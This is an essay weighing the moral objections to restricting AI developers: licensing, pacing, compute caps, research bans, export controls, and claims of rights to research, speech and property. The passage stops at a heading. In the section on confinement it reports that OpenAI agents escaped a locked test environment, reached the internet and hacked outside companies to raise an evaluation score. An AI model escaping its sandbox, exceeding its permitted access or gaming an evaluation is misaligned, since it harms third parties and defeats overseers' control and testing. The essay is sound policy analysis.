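# The Moral Objection to Containing AI by Restricting Its Developers

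## The proposals, and how a moral objection differs from a practical one

Containment by restriction is the attempt to keep artificial intelligence safe by limiting what its developers may build, train, publish or buy. Developers are the companies, laboratories, researchers and state programmes that build advanced AI. The restrictions aim mainly at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Supporters most fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. They fear this most from superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

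Much of the public argument is about whether such restrictions could work, such as whether rival states would join and whether inspectors could find hidden computers. It is a separate question whether restrictions that worked would be justified. Stopping people from doing research, running a business or buying equipment normally requires a good reason, and the reason must be stronger when the disaster to be prevented may never happen. The moral objection is that the reasons given for these restrictions are not strong enough.

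Older writing on AI safety used "containment" to mean locking a finished system in a sealed computer and letting it reach the world only through trained gatekeepers, rather than restricting its developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that idea in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a system with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that any channel wide enough to make it useful is wide enough for harm. In their example, an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, still acts on the world through her if she carries out its plans for a technology she does not understand. Confinement has also failed in practice with much weaker systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing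 environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Confinement puts limits on a machine. Restriction puts them on people, who can complain that someone has wronged them.

### What the proposals would forbid

The mildest of the recent initiatives does not call for any prohibition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement. The Center for American Progress noted that it does not define the pacing mechanisms.

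A safety licence would be the lightest real restriction. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, describes one version in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026). Before each new step of potentially dangerous development, a company would submit a safety case (a documented argument that the step is safe) to a regulator that is not competing to develop AI. The company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that the project met clear standards. Carlsmith compares this to existing regulation of nuclear power and commercial flight. Companies would keep their trade secrets and continue to compete, but they could no longer decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to build.

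Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that adds required risk assessments, testing and audits, along with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. Such a law would require frontier companies to let outsiders watch them work and would limit how fast they could let the current model build the next one.

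Limits on training compute are blunter, because they count only the arithmetic used to make a system, regardless of what it can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring; smaller ones would need neither. By the researchers' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so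 a company could not lawfully repeat training runs whose results anyone can already download. The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility, a rule that would affect few private citizens but might affect a university department.

A cap on computation becomes less effective over time because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years (3⁴ is 81), close to the threshold below which nobody would monitor training. The draft therefore also bans research on methods for training frontier models and research that would help people evade verification. Scher and colleagues guess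 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and they cite American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as one precedent. A computer scientist in a covered field could no longer pursue, or presumably publish, work that may involve little more than mathematics and modest experiments.

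Export controls affect people who have no say in the law. They legally bind the seller of chips or chipmaking machinery, but the foreign buyer loses the goods. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backs restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Under the MIRI draft, states outside the agreement would lose access to any chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

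The most severe proposal is a worldwide halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until the public strongly supported going ahead and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and keep control. Tens of thousands of people signed. The MIRI draft shows what this might look like as law. Every party would forbid superintelligence, and activities that materially advance toward it, for as long as the danger lasts, potentially decades. An Executive Council, starting with the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. The parties would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could escalate to disrupting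 a project by other means. They would presume that anyone doing unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aiming for superintelligence.

Legislators have taken up the idea but not enacted it. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress. The US and Chinese governments, whose consent matters most, have been cool even towards pacing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said no ("whoever wins AI wins") and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect an American monopoly. Amodei still rejected anything stronger than pacing in his November essay, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible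 and undesirable".

### A test for telling the objections apart

Amodei's phrase combines a practical objection with a moral one. Calling a pause infeasible is a practical objection, a claim that nobody would adopt the restriction, nobody could enforce it, or it would not achieve its aim. A moral objection is a claim that the restriction would wrong someone, or would lack justification, even if it worked as intended.

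A practical objection to a restriction would disappear if the restriction worked perfectly. If someone would still have a complaint, there is a moral objection to answer, whatever the policy's chances of success.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause, and they fare differently under the test. His worry that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first disappears if the pause binds those states too. His point that AI has great benefits still applies, since even a perfectly enforced pause would delay those benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely. If he is right, even a pause that works would avert little danger, and its burdens would be unjustified. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, put nearly the same test to Amodei, asking him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant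 party, and if not, to say openly that his other reasons suffice on their own. The request is fair. An objector who answers yes should be helping to look for ways to bind the others, while one who answers no needs to make an argument about benefits and risks that doesn't depend on China.

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes idealised restraint from real restraint. Idealised restraint is fully effective across all relevant actors, can be started and stopped through rational decisions, and has minimal bad side effects beyond those that slowing AI strictly implies. He thinks a wise civilisation would, under those conditions, delay superintelligence by at least several years while it learned how to make the technology safe. But he thinks the most important questions concern real restraint, which meets none of these conditions. A treaty might fail, succeed by concentrating power in a few hands,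 or give an advantage to authoritarian governments.

For sorting objections, though, his idealisation removes slightly too much. If inspectors read a researcher's messages, the reading is part of how the restriction works, and the researcher's complaint should not vanish because we stipulate minimal side effects. The test works better if we imagine the proposal succeeding completely by the means it names. Whether gentler means would also have succeeded is a separate question, and partly a factual one.

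Supporters of restriction can blur the line between moral and practical arguments as easily as opponents can. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend their ban as necessary for preventing superintelligence, a claim they call "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one". Read that way, the defence shows that the ban serves the goal, but not that anyone may impose it, because a measure can be necessary for a good end and still be wrong. They make their moral case elsewhere in the paper, where they claim that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

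### Five common complaints

The most frequent objection to restricting American developers, that China will not stop, is a practical one. Nobody would raise it if China did stop, and evidence can strengthen or weaken it, whereas evidence cannot settle whether a right exists. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work closely. It concludes that restricting the inputs of American companies would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, are more pessimistic about agreements. In Shapira's interview with them, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate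 would have to ratify it, and adds that nobody today has the technology to verify that China has stopped. None of these arguments implies that a working treaty would wrong anybody.

The objection that restrictions punish the innocent passes the test, because a developer whose project would have harmed nobody loses something she had a claim to keep, even if the policy succeeds. "Punish" is too strong a word for most of the proposals, since requiring a licence doesn't imply blame, though the MIRI draft comes closer to blame by presuming the worst of unauthorised projects. The objection is also partly practical, since rules catch harmless projects largely because nobody can yet tell them from dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they set their thresholds low for that reason. Better measurement would reduce the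 number of innocent people caught, and might be the best reply to those who still are.

The objection "it needs a police state" combines a moral claim, that nobody should have to live under pervasive surveillance, with a factual claim that containing AI would require it. The two are harder to separate here because whether the factual claim is true seems to depend on the proposal. Frontier AI depends on expensive chips from a handful of suppliers, so a government can track the chips without tracking many people. Algorithms need no such equipment, and Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody is doing secret research anywhere would take a surveillance apparatus that is "extremely scary in itself". The objection is therefore stronger against research bans than against compute limits.

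The objection "It costs lives" still applies in full under Carlsmith's idealisation, because delay is the one harm that the idealisation leaves in place by definition. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases, some people will die waiting for it even under a perfect restriction. We can only guess how many, since the number depends on what the technology could do and how soon. That uncertainty affects how much weight the objection carries, but not whether it is a moral one.

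The objection that "nobody voted for it" concerns legitimacy, an institution's right to make and enforce rules, regardless of whether the rules are good. An effective rule can still lack legitimacy, so the objection applies even to a rule that saves everyone. Unlike the objection about lost lives, it could be resolved by a procedure. The proposals address this unevenly. The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. The MIRI draft would give two governments the power to decide rules for the whole world, which also raises the question of whether the treaty's terms are equal.

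### Rights that give way

A complaint that passes the test does not by itself settle the argument. Most philosophers who write about rights regard them as pro tanto, meaning that a right always counts but strong enough reasons can outweigh it. Judith Jarvis Thomson drew a related distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it with or without justification, and violating it, which is acting against it without justification.

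Joel Feinberg gave the standard example. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. She infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it, because saving her life justified the break-in. The owner still has that right, though, and can reasonably expect her to pay for the furniture.

If developers have a pro tanto right to do research and to trade, every proposal above infringes it in some way, from the licence that makes a company wait to the treaty that ends a line of work for decades. A supporter of restriction can admit this. The dispute is over whether the infringement is also a violation, which depends on how strong the reasons are and whether a lesser measure would do. An absolute right would make every infringement a violation, but it would also forbid much ordinary law, including safety rules for aircraft and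 drugs. Even when a restriction is justified, those who impose it may owe developers something, as the hiker owes for the furniture, perhaps compensation for a closed laboratory or at least an effort to keep the closure short.

### When practical facts carry moral weight

Sorting an objection as practical does not make it morally idle. Facts about what will happen can change what people ought to do.

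The familiar argument from infeasibility uses the principle, usually traced to Kant, that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If nobody can bring about a worldwide halt, nobody has a duty to. Much depends on what counts as being unable. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a setting. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, make it less probable, and people can loosen them over time. If an outcome is not strictly impossible, its feasibility is a matter of degree, measured by how likely the agent would be to succeed if it tried.

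Nearly all the obstacles to a treaty on superintelligence, such as Senate votes, commercial pressure, and distrust between Washington and Beijing, are soft constraints. The difficulty of verification comes closest to a hard constraint. If no method could ever detect secret work on algorithms, no state could truthfully promise to detect it, and a duty to guarantee a total ban on research would lapse.

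The political philosopher David Estlund has argued, most fully in *Utopophobia* (2020), that a duty doesn't disappear just because someone is unlikely to fulfill it. A lecturer could easily dance like a chicken in front of the class. He almost certainly won't, but nobody concludes from this that he can't. The same reasoning applies to governments. A president who could negotiate a halt but refuses to cannot cite his refusal as proof that a halt was never required of him. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces that its rivals will cheat gives them a reason to do so.

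A well-known puzzle by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter shows a limit to Estlund's point. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. He could accept the task and write the review, and he ought to. But if he accepts, he will in fact never write it. Many people think that, given this failing, he should decline and let someone reliable do it. Similarly, it may be that the United States and China ought to halt together, but that neither ought to halt alone if the other will not follow. The joint duty remains even if they are unlikely to fulfil it, but it does not settle what either should do alone.

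A middle course is to make a pause more feasible. Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duty" for an obligation to expand what one will be able to do later, and "Pacing the Frontier" comes close to invoking one. As reproduced in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, it says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asks the government to support an effort to develop them. Anyone who believes that a pause is desirable but currently infeasible has a reason to sign.

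Practical failure matters more directly to morality when a restriction infringes someone's rights. The protection a restriction provides justifies the infringement. If closing a laboratory or cancelling a chip order provides no protection, it burdens someone for nothing, and the infringement becomes a violation. The claim that a restriction will not work is then a premise of a moral argument, and supporters of restriction cannot dismiss it as a technical detail.

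Limiting computing power has some value even if the protection is temporary. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over three halvings, or somewhat more than two years, to match a leader who had stopped. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. He expects the real delays to be longer because a pause would itself slow research on algorithms, although AI that automates such research could shorten them. On these estimates, a compute limit would provide years of protection, and Carlsmith thinks the early years of a pause would be the most valuable for safety research. The estimates also weaken the case for a fixed ban of several decades that relies on compute limits alone, because it would continue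 to burden people long after it had stopped protecting anyone.

The remaining route concerns fairness to those who comply. If only scrupulous developers obey a rule, they give up customers and influence to less scrupulous ones, and the public is hardly safer. Each developer might be glad to obey if it were sure the others would too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

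Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two countries. One estimates the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, since it lowers the risk and wins the better position afterwards. But if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a favourable place in the world order may well not be worth that. Each country would therefore prefer to hold back if the other does. Carlsmith adds that a government or company that does not believe in the danger will race whatever assurances it receives.

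Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, illustrates the problem. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had revised its own safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. She adds that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over more customers, investors and top researchers.

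Commercial interest surely played a part in these changes, but a company that pauses alone does make a sacrifice for a benefit that may never arrive. It can fairly object to a rule that demands this of conscientious companies and exempts the rest. Companies sometimes infer too much from this complaint. It counts against pledges that bind only those who make them, and so it favours an enforceable restriction. It gives no reason to leave all developers free. Nor does it show that carrying on is permissible, since the fact that someone else will impose a grave risk on the public is usually a poor excuse for imposing it oneself. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He attaches no condition about the lead, which is in slight tension with the February revision.

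By November 2026 the argument had turned to whether developers must stop even without assurance that others will. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the position that they must, labeling it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes a definition of SURA as the view that companies convinced of the danger are morally obliged to stop whether or not the race continues without them. Alexander objects that this sacrifices the influence of careful companies, which the world will need if there is no global pause. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

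Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander has picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company halts its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the others do not follow. This limits how much a scrupulous company can lose. Irving also thinks Alexander oversimplifies the game theory. He argues that getting a company to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than convincing it just to pause, because a conditional pause requires the company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

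## Developers' freedom to research, build and trade

A company that pauses by choice, as Irving recommends, gives up a freedom it could have kept using. When a government orders the pause, the company can complain that it had a right to continue. In steps, the complaint is:

1. Developers have a right to do a certain thing, such as study learning algorithms, publish a model or buy computers.
2. The restriction stops them from doing it.
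3. They have done nothing to forfeit the right.
4. Therefore the restriction wrongs them.

If the right is pro tanto, meaning that stronger reasons can override it, these steps show only an infringement, and the objector must also argue that no stronger reasons justify it. The claim that developers have not forfeited the right is fairly plausible, since most have harmed nobody, unless exposing others to serious risk is enough to forfeit it. A more common problem is that the objector describes the right too broadly. "A right to do research" could mean a right to ask any question or a right to build any machine that would answer it, and the reasons for protecting the first may not apply to the second. The reasons also differ between inquiry, expression, and property and trade.

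### Freedom of inquiry

Scientists often appeal to their freedom, but Bayertz (2006), in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom*, found few systematic attempts to justify it. Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, made the same complaint and then reconstructed two arguments. The epistemological argument is that researchers need freedom to pursue knowledge efficiently as a community. Nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so researchers will probably learn more together if they choose their own problems than if they follow a planner. The political argument is that citizens rely on scientific knowledge to form their political preferences, so scientists must be able to produce it independently of the major political powers.

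Neither argument gives a company much protection against a cap on its largest training runs. The epistemological argument counts efficient learning as a benefit but gives no way to judge how much danger that benefit is worth. The political argument is about knowledge that reaches citizens, and a company's secret training methods don't reach them. It applies much better to an outside researcher who wants to show that a popular model is dangerous, or that a government has exaggerated the danger. A state with power over all AI research could silence such researchers. Even so, Wilholt concludes in *Scientific freedom* that both arguments depend on several preconditions and that society must weigh them against other interests in each case. He thinks an appeal to scientific freedom should open a public debate rather than settle the matter.

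The law professor John Robertson offered a different ground in *Scientist's Right to Research* (1978), which treated research as a precondition of speech. He argued that if a government may not stop people from publishing findings, it should not be able to get the same result by stopping the research. He still allowed the state to regulate dangerous methods, as long as it was targeting the danger and not the knowledge. The US Supreme Court has never squarely addressed whether the Constitution guarantees a right to do research, according to *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*. California's voters created a right to do stem cell research in 2004, along with $3 billion in funding. According to Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, the state hoped to attract researchers who would boost its economy. That purpose makes the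 right look more like industrial policy than recognition of something scientists were already owed.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. But Article 4 permits legal limits that are compatible with the nature of these rights and promote the general welfare in a democratic society. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

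All of these grounds support inquiry, but in AI it can be hard to separate inquiry from building the thing being studied. A physicist can calculate how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction without assembling that much uranium, but a machine learning researcher may have no way to learn what ten times more computation would do to a model except by training it. Developers could therefore argue that freedom of inquiry must cover the training run.

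Freedom of inquiry protects researchers' right to ask a question, but in other fields it has never protected every method of answering it. Medical researchers may not infect people without their consent, even when no other experiment would answer their question. A training run that endangers nobody has a good claim to protection, but a developer's freedom to inquire can't establish that a run is safe.

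A ban on research into algorithms, like the one in the MIRI draft, differs from a compute limit because it prohibits the inquiry itself. Its supporters can't rely on the usual distinction between ideas and dangerous methods. They have to argue that some knowledge is too dangerous for anyone to have, which is a far broader claim than a compute limit requires. The claim has some basis, since knowledge can do harm without any dangerous experiment. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, for example, warned that genetic tests would confront people with devastating news about themselves and cause others to lose their jobs or insurance.

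### Freedom of expression

The argument that software deserves the same protection as speech grew out of a fight over encryption. In the 1990s, people needed the US government's permission to export encryption software, and the government counted publication as export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department to let him share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The department refused to let him share either the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm.

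*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the lawsuit Bernstein then brought. A district court held that the First Amendment, which protects speech from the US government, covered both the paper and the code. It also suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, was a protected language. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly left object code aside. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing, so the best-known decision in the field has no legal force.

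It has still been influential. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, another appeals court held that source code is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming, and that what the software does is relevant to the government's interest in regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. The slogan "code is speech" omits these limits. As Rozenshtein puts it, the cases show only that being code does not stop something from being speech. Neither *Junger* nor *Corley* applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, but *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that any advance ban on publishing code must survive it.

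The current dispute is about model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who downloads them can use the model without the developer's permission. In comments to a US agency, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) warned that the First Amendment may limit what the government can do about open models. Rozenshtein thinks it rarely will, because weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine and even a skilled engineer can't read them. Using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he argues that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but this doesn't make the padlock speech, any more than robbing a bank is speech about how to rob banks. He allows exceptions, such as when someone posts weights to protest AI regulation, or when a restriction is so tight that people cannot use the models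 at all.

An opposing article in Lawfare argues that laws aimed at large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. It excludes systems that play Go or fold proteins, which shows how much the argument depends on a model's output. The argument would be strong if a government limited a chatbot because of its opinions. But a limit on computing power applies whether the model will write essays or fold proteins, so it is much harder to describe as censorship.

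Constitutional law binds only one country, so it can't settle the moral question of why anyone should protect the publication of weights. Developers don't usually publish weights to say something. The better reason to protect publication is that it lets other people study the model, modify it, or use it for purposes that a company or government dislikes. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, similarly argues that free expression requires access to the best tools. This gives users a real claim to have capable models available, but a weaker claim to the most capable model, particularly if it would also help an attacker. Files for 3D-printed guns raise the same problem with less at stake, since they convey information and also let a stranger with a printer make a gun. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts how the State Department ordered Cody Wilson,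 who made the first such gun, to take his files down.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but maintains that developers who release weights should have to reduce risks like everyone else. A US export rule on model weights exempted open ones because, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, officials judged that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh" the risks. That reasoning had little to do with rights, and the next model could change the judgement. The government began to rescind the rule in May 2025.

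Freedom of expression also protects developers from punishment for their opinions. EFF recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans, and that the government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. The administration later barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but did not restrict models that EFF considers similarly capable. EFF suspects retaliation, though it is an interested party because it filed briefs in the case. If EFF is right, officials wronged Anthropic, even if the same restrictions would have been fair as a general rule. Licensing is the proposal most open to this abuse, because officials can hide their reasons for refusing a licence. Clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a court would help prevent this.

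The free-expression argument is strongest for papers, lectures and conversations between researchers, which nobody disputes are expression. The precedents for restricting these are weaker than supporters of a research ban suggest. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere.

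### Property and the right to compute

Advocates of economic liberty have had more success with legislatures than with philosophers. In April 2025 the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) became the first law of its kind. It bases a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computers, on the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. Any state or local restriction on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve.

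Montana's law in effect applies strict scrutiny to restrictions on owning computational resources such as servers. American courts normally reserve this demanding test for laws that burden rights such as speech, and let governments regulate business for any rational purpose. The law defines computational resources very broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and even analogue tools.

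The Act would nonetheless do little to stop the proposals for containing AI. It binds only state and local government and leaves federal law untouched, and most of the proposals are national or international. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, but the list is open-ended, and preventing a mass catastrophe would surely qualify. A developer would then have to argue that the restriction was broader than the danger required. The Act also protects computing "for lawful purposes", so if Montana made large unlicensed training runs a crime, the state could argue that they no longer had a lawful purpose. A court might well reject that reading because it would let any prohibition escape the Act.

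Supporters of Montana's right-to-compute law sometimes misdescribe it. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) credits Montana with requiring companies to create a shutdown mechanism, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI need only a risk management policy.

Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The House had rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Ohio's bill would go further than Montana's Act because it names the "development" of computational resources as well as their use and possession, as the Ohio Legislative Service Commission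 explains. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's bill went to committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows no movement since. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that these laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large corporations are racing to build data centres.

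A statute that creates a legal right doesn't show that a moral right already existed. Philosophers disagree about how much economic freedom morality protects. John Rawls counted the right to hold personal property among the basic liberties, but not the right to own productive assets. John Tomasi, in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), replied that running a business can be as central to a person's life as practising a religion. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, noted that owning a knife doesn't entitle him to leave it in someone else's chest. Ownership of chips is limited in the same way, and the disagreement is over which uses of them violate other people's rights.

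Tomasi's argument seems right about a person who builds a small software company, and the right to keep a computer at home without explaining oneself to the state is worth having. The argument is harder to apply to a data centre that cost billions of dollars, because owning 100,000 specialised chips may make someone a great deal of money, but nobody's independence or way of life depends on it. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 advanced chips, a university laboratory that owned 20 would have a better complaint than a large company.

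Freedom to trade is a weaker objection still when the goods are dangerous. An export control stops a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, and each loses something. But most people think an arms maker wrongs someone by selling to whoever pays, so a seller of chips has to argue that chips are not dangerous in the way arms are.

### Whose rights are they?

Most frontier developers are companies, and it is unclear whether a company can have moral rights. Right-to-compute advocates do not address this question. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* says Montana's right to compute belongs to "individuals and organizations", but the Act refers to the fundamental rights of citizens.

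A company can own property, sign contracts and make decisions that no single employee made, so some philosophers conclude that it is an agent with responsibilities. Even if they are right, its interests may not matter in themselves. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), accept that organisations are agents but argue that the rights we give them should depend on what is good for individual people. This seems the better view. A company does not suffer when it closes, and if nobody connected with it were worse off, it is hard to see who would have a complaint.

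The people behind a company do have complaints, but not always the ones the company makes on their behalf. Shareholders lose money. A researcher loses a chance to do work she cares about, but she never had a right to her employer's computers, and her manager could have cancelled the project without infringing her freedom of inquiry. A compute cap therefore takes less from her than it seems to. A research ban would also apply to work she did outside her job, so she would have a complaint of her own. Customers lose a product, and their interests can justify strong protection for companies, just as a newspaper company's right to publish matters a great deal because its readers and writers matter. State laboratories have no claim to liberty against their own governments, so any right that a state programme has must rest on national self-government.

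### Mill's limit

John Stuart Mill gave the standard account of the limits of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good and other people's disapproval aren't sufficient reasons. Society may interfere to prevent harm to others but doesn't always have to, since interference may do more damage than the harm itself.

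Mill's harm principle rules out some reasons for restricting AI. Under it, a government may not ban research because the idea of a machine smarter than people is distasteful, or because it thinks programmers would lead better lives doing something else. But nearly everyone who wants to restrict frontier AI is worried about harm to others, so developers cannot defeat the case for restrictions by appealing to the principle alone.

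Mill was less protective of commerce than his modern admirers tend to be. He called trade "a social act" and held that restrictions on it, though often foolish, do not infringe the liberty he was defending. He defended free trade on the separate ground that it makes goods better and cheaper. On that view, an export control on chips needs a good economic and security case, but it does not infringe the seller's liberty. Buyers can sometimes object on grounds of liberty, because Mill opposed restrictions meant to make a product impossible to get.

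Mill's example was poison. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it, but people also need it for innocent purposes, and a ban would prevent those too. Mill preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. A register of advanced chips would be very similar, as would a rule requiring developers to report large training runs. But his remedy depends on the authorities being able to use the record after a crime to find the murderer. It would be of little use against the kind of disaster that supporters of restriction fear, which would leave nobody able to act.

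The harm principle is harder to apply to harm that may never occur. Mill wrote that conduct leaves the province of liberty when it brings "a definite risk of damage" to others. He did not explain how likely the damage must be, or whether a risk is definite when experts' estimates range from negligible to 50%. Joel Feinberg, who developed the principle in *Harm to Others* (1984), proposed that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify a restriction, and that the value of the conduct weighs against restricting it. This is sensible, but applying it to AI requires an estimate of the danger, which the harm principle cannot supply.

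Mill also gave opinions more protection than actions, but how much depended on the circumstances. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could be punished for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A paper on training methods is ordinarily like the newspaper article. It becomes more like the speech if readers could quickly use it to build something nobody could contain. Whether any AI paper fits that description is again a question of fact.

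### Earlier limits on research

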